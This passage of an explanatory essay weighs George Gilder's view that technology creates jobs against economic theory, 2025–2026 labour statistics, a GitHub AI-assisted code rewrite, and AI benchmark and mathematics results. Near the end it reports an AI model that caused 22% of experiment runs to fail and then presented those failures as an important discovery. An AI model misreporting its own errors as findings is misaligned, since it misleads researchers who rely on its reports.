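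Hinton compares prediction to driving in fog, and says that people can see clearly for a year or two but have no idea what will happen in ten. That uncertainty applies both to his own forecast of mass unemployment and to Gilder's optimism.

### How economists reply

One reply comes from comparative advantage, which David Ricardo used in 1817 to explain why a country gains from trade even if its partner is better at making everything. Suppose an hour of computing can produce 100 reports or 20 lesson plans, while a person can produce one of either in the same time. The computer is better at both, but it gives up five reports for every lesson plan it makes, while the person gives up only one. If there isn't enough computing to do all the work, it makes sense to use the computer for reports and hire the person to write lesson plans.

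So comparative advantage could leave people with work even if AI were better at every task, but it doesn't guarantee that they can make a living. If an hour of computing costs $1,000, a lesson plan from the computer costs $50, and a person can earn up to $50 an hour by competing with it. If an hour of computing costs $10, the lesson plan costs 50 cents, and the person can earn no more than 50 cents an hour. Nobody can live on that in a rich country, and minimum wage laws would forbid it.

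Another reply is that the economy keeps producing new occupations. About 60% of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940, according to research by Autor and his co-authors that AEI cites. This supports Gilder's point that nobody can list the jobs of the future. However, people filled those occupations because machines couldn't do the work. If AI learns new kinds of work as fast as people do, a new occupation may not employ many people.

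Autor is optimistic for reasons that conflict with Gilder's. He thinks AI can improvise and exercise expert judgement, which Gilder denies. Autor hopes it will guide people with some training through decisions that only doctors, lawyers and other highly educated professionals make now. He also expects rich countries to run out of workers before they run out of jobs, because birth rates have fallen so much. If Autor is right, AI could help many workers even if Gilder is wrong about its creativity.

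But Autor also explains that expertise pays well only when it is scarce. American air traffic controllers earned a median of $132,250 in 2022, almost four times as much as crossing guards, largely because their job takes years of training. If AI lets many more people do expert work, some of them will earn more, but today's experts may earn less. Autor calls his thesis "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable".

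AEI's article adds that people may want other people to serve them. Richer customers already pay for live music and personal trainers even though recordings and apps are cheaper, and families may prefer human carers for elderly parents. This seems plausible for some jobs, but Autor notes that care work, cleaning and food service pay badly because most people can learn them quickly. If many office workers moved into these jobs, pay could fall further.

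AEI also suggests that great abundance might lead many people to choose to work less. This outcome is optimistic, but fairly close to the life on the beach that Gilder calls delusional.

### More entrepreneurs and fewer workers

Gilder's own forecast in the 2023 interview is more complicated than a rise in jobs. He told Gain that a growing number of companies are doing more "with fewer and fewer people". He said the result is "more entrepreneurs and fewer workers", which he called an enhancement of human liberty.

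This is consistent with "the more technology, the more jobs" only if running a business counts as a job and enough people do it. Suppose 1,000 companies employ 50 people each, or 50,000 in total. If AI lets each company manage with 10 people, it would take 5,000 such companies to employ the same number. Mind Matters' *Gilder* (2023) describes his optimism as a view about long-term job creation, but he gave Gain no estimate of how many new companies there would be or how soon.

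For many people, starting a business is also a poor substitute for a salary. It takes savings or investors, and in Gilder's own theory each new business is an experiment that may fail. If progress depends on a few exceptionally talented people, as he believes, it is hard to see why most displaced clerks would succeed as entrepreneurs.

He called the shift from workers to entrepreneurs "really the history of increased human productivity", but industrialisation often replaced entrepreneurs with workers. The handloom weavers whom the factories ruined had worked in their own small workshops, while the factories ran on hired labour. AI might reverse that trend by making very small companies more competitive, but this would be a break with history.

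## What do the jobs data and AI's abilities show in 2025 and 2026?

Researchers have measured much of what Gilder's forecast depends on, including how many Americans have jobs, whom companies hire and what AI can do without help. None of them set out to test the forecast itself, and Gilder gives few numbers or dates for it.

### Total employment

The US unemployment rate fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Four years after the release of ChatGPT, the United States doesn't have mass unemployment. However, the rate fell because people left the labour force, not because more people had jobs.

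| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 163.8 million | 163.6 million |
| Unemployed | 7.8 million | 6.9 million |
| Neither working nor looking for work | 103.1 million | 105.3 million |

The share of adults who were working or looking for work fell from 62.5% to 61.8%. If it had stayed at 62.5% with the same number of jobs, unemployment would have been about 5.1%. People stop looking for work for many reasons, such as retirement, so AI may have had nothing to do with the drop. Unemployment among people over 25 with a degree also fell, from 2.9% to 2.4%, which one would not expect if AI were already destroying office work on a large scale.

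Economists call an occupation "exposed" to AI if AI could do or speed up much of its work. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, divides workers into five groups by exposure. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and 0.85 points in the least exposed. If AI were the main cause, unemployment should have risen more in the most exposed group. The brief concludes that AI's effect on total employment is probably small so far. The Budget Lab at Yale had reached a similar view earlier. It found that the share of workers in highly exposed jobs had stayed steady since ChatGPT came out, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*.

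Only 5% of firms in a Census Bureau survey report that AI has affected their employment, and as many report gains as losses. SIEPR also cites a study by Ramp, an expense management company, in which firms that bought AI tools increased their employment by 10% over the next two years. Gilder could cite this as an example of technology making workers worth hiring. But growing companies have more money to spend on AI, so the growth may explain the spending. Technology firms are also overrepresented among Ramp's customers.

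Some companies have blamed AI for layoffs. The brief casts doubt on many of these announcements, because some firms overhired during the pandemic and others want to free up cash to invest in AI. Human resources executives told researchers that AI's effects are easier to see in the jobs companies decide not to fill.

### Young workers

That kind of effect would hurt people looking for their first job. Unemployment among recent American graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier.

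The best-known study of the problem, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. It compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI with workers of the same age in the other three fifths. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the results every month, says the main sample covers 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

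Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations fell by about 11% between then and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in the data for July 2025, according to Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

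A loss of this size can go unnoticed in national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the sample, so even if all of them had worked in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall would have been only 1.4% of the total.

Most of the gap comes from companies hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI for substitution. Where they use it more for augmentation, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This supports Gilder's view that augmentation protects jobs, but it also shows that employers don't always choose augmentation. For the youngest workers, however, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds no clear relationship between how much an occupation uses AI for augmentation and how they have fared.

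Brynjolfsson and colleagues also distinguish between knowledge learned from textbooks and knowledge learned through practice. Young workers have lost ground in occupations that depend on textbook knowledge, while experienced workers have gained in those that depend on practical knowledge. This is a problem for Gilder's prediction that AI will take over routine functions and leave the decisions to people, because people learn to make those decisions by doing the routine research and writing that make up much of junior jobs.

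The main criticism of the study is that AI may not have caused the gap. The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in exposed occupations began to fall between those dates. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors added their broadest set of controls, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. They now think other causes probably explain the earlier losses. The gap also shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But it has kept widening since interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. They describe the results as early indicators and do not say that AI caused the decline. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* is more cautious and calls claims of harm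 to particular groups of workers premature.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) test AI's effect more directly by recording which workers used it. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark, in 11 highly exposed occupations including accountants, journalists and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared users with non-users before and after chatbots arrived. By December 2024, using a chatbot had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, and the results rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction.

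Employment of young workers in exposed occupations also declined in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young staff more than other workplaces did. This seriously weakens the case that AI caused the decline, at least up to 2024. However, the comparison would not detect job losses that affected both groups equally, and it ends before AI agents could do long tasks by themselves.

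The Danish study offers some direct support for Gilder's prediction that workers will find other things to do. About 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job, and 17% of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI's output. But these workers didn't earn more on average.

### Productivity and pay

Gilder assumes that technology makes workers more productive, and experiments on particular tasks mostly support this. In one study that SIEPR describes, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by 15%. New and less skilled workers improved by 30%, while the most skilled did not improve.

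National productivity growth has been less impressive so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of the range for the previous two years. AI may take a while to affect these figures, because companies have to reorganise before they can make good use of it.

Workers are also getting a smaller share of the economy's income. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That put 2026 on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929.

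The labour share can fall without anyone losing a job. Suppose 100 workers produce $20 million of output a year and receive $10 million of it, a 50% share. AI then helps them produce $22 million, and their employer raises their total pay to $10.4 million. All 100 still have jobs and each earns 4% more, but their share has fallen to 47%.

Labor's share of income falls when hourly pay rises more slowly than output per hour and prices combined. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that average hourly earnings rose by 3.0% in the year to November 2026. If output per hour rose by 2.1%, prices had to rise by less than about 0.9% for pay to keep up, under half the Federal Reserve's inflation target. This calculation is rough because the two figures cover slightly different periods and earnings leave out benefits.

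The labour share was gradually falling long before ChatGPT, so AI may not have caused the decline. The decline could also reflect people leaving jobs to start businesses, which Gilder wants. When an employee leaves to start an unincorporated business, statisticians reclassify their income from employee pay to business income. A country with "more entrepreneurs and fewer workers" would therefore have a lower labour share even if nobody earned less.

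### Are there more entrepreneurs?

The Census Bureau's count of applications to start a business rose from about 3.5 million in 2019 to about 5.4 million in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a high number today wouldn't show that AI is responsible. Most applications also never lead to a company with employees.

The official jobs report allows a rough check on self-employment because it combines two surveys. The household survey counts people who work for themselves, while the employer survey counts people on payrolls and mostly leaves the self-employed out. If many people were giving up jobs to start businesses, the household count should grow faster than the payroll count. But payrolls grew by an average of 67,000 a month in the year to October 2026, or about 800,000 in total, while the household count fell by about 120,000 in the year to November. This is weak evidence, because the surveys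 differ in other ways and the household one is noisy, but it shows no sign of the shift that Gilder described.

AI may not help everyone who starts a business. When researchers gave an AI assistant to entrepreneurs in Kenya, the less skilled ones ended up with lower revenue and profits than similar entrepreneurs without it, according to SIEPR. They tended to follow generic advice that was bad for their business, while more skilled entrepreneurs picked out the suggestions that suited theirs. The result fits Gilder's view that human judgement still matters, but it also suggests that AI may not make up for a displaced clerk's lack of business experience.

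### One engineer and 800,000 lines of code

GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, offers a good example of one person doing the work of many. In 2026 it rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in the programming language Rust. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the new version has over 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. One engineer, Stephen Toub, did most of the work using AI agents, with a team behind him. He estimated that the rewrite took about $120,000 in AI fees and three weeks of his own time, and that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

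AI is unusually well suited to rewriting software because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do, and agents can test their work against it. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes how GitHub moved one component at a time, with people reviewing the changes. A new product has no old version to copy, so someone has to decide what it should do and how it should feel to use. Engineer's Codex warns that even in a rewrite, agents can miss hidden behaviour in the old system.

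The team whose jobs AI might seem to have eliminated would probably never have existed. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says that a rewrite this size "wasn't affordable before agents". Every software company has a backlog of improvements that were never worth an engineer's time, and many of them now are. Gilder means this when he says there is no fixed amount of work.

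The extra work will employ as many engineers as before only if the backlog of projects is very long. Suppose the old method would have taken six engineers a year and a half, or nine years of work in total. At three weeks each, GitHub would need about 150 more projects like this one to use up the same amount of engineering time. The real number is lower because the three weeks leave out the time of Toub's colleagues, but it would still be large.

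The example is also weak evidence of who gets hired. Toub is one of the most senior engineers at Microsoft, which sells the tool he used. SIEPR reports that advertisements for software developers have recently been growing faster than those for other occupations, but the payroll data show large falls in employment among developers aged 22 to 25. Both could be true if companies want more people like Toub and fewer beginners.

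### Can AI do creative work?

Gilder thinks AI can't do the creative part of work, so people will keep it. His main evidence in the 2026 review is François Chollet's ARC test, a set of puzzles. Gilder treats it as a test of creativity because he thinks new skills require creativity.

The near-zero scores he quotes are badly out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports scores of 98.5% on the original version of the test and 95.0% on a harder second version. The third version puts the system in unfamiliar interactive environments, where it has to work out what to do. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it, compared with 7.8% for the company's previous model, and needed no more actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

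Gilder chose the ARC test, but neither a high score nor a low one proves whether a system is creative. Solving someone else's puzzle is different from having an original idea.

AI's results in mathematics are better evidence, because nobody knew the answers beforehand. The most famous is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which settled a question about the pattern of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. OpenAI had already announced two smaller results about primes. For more than a decade, the best result showed that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered that number to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped lower it to 186. The model also improved part of a formula for unusually large gaps between primes, which nobody had managed in over 80 years.

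These are surprises by any ordinary standard, including the one Gilder borrows from Shannon. He could answer that mathematics is like Go, a closed world of symbols in which a machine has the advantage. His review credits AI with skill in logic and mathematics, which he says blinds it to the "murky, multifaceted maelstrom of the actual world". This answer would explain AI's success, but Gilder would have to give up the claim that AI can't be creative, because finding a proof that generations of mathematicians missed is clearly creative work.

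Mathematics is also paid work. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026), by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff at MIT, reports survey answers from 268 mathematics graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. These are expectations rather than job losses, and universities also employ mathematicians to teach. But Gilder's argument implies that such highly trained people in a creative profession should be among the last to worry.

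The evidence from less tidy work fits Gilder's view better. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own offices, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and grades their work by the standard it would apply to its staff. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the latest round met that standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings.

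*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake GPT-6 Astra made in an earlier round, while running a small experiment on other AI models. Astra gave the models too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. This is close to what Gilder means by confusing the map with the territory, although human researchers sometimes make the same mistake.

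AI is improving at this sort of work too, though human professionals still do better on most projects. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and graphic design, at least as well as a paid professional. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best system managed 2.5% when the index began and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%.

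There is also some evidence that AI makes ideas more alike. In an experiment that SIEPR cites, AI helped weaker writers produce better stories, but the stories resembled one another more than those people wrote without AI. Another study found that scientists who use AI publish more papers but, as a group, study a narrower range of topics. These findings fit Gilder's description of ChatGPT as "a consensus engine" and suggest that people with unusual ideas could become more valuable.

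These results don't settle Gilder's philosophical claim that AI can't think, which he could maintain however many theorems AI proves. Evidence can refute his economic claim that AI can't do creative work, and in mathematics it already has. The two claims are connected only if a lack of understanding causes mistakes that employers care about. It may cause such mistakes in Epoch's research tasks, where someone still has to check everything. But Epoch dropped one simple chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch's staff now leave part of that job to AI.
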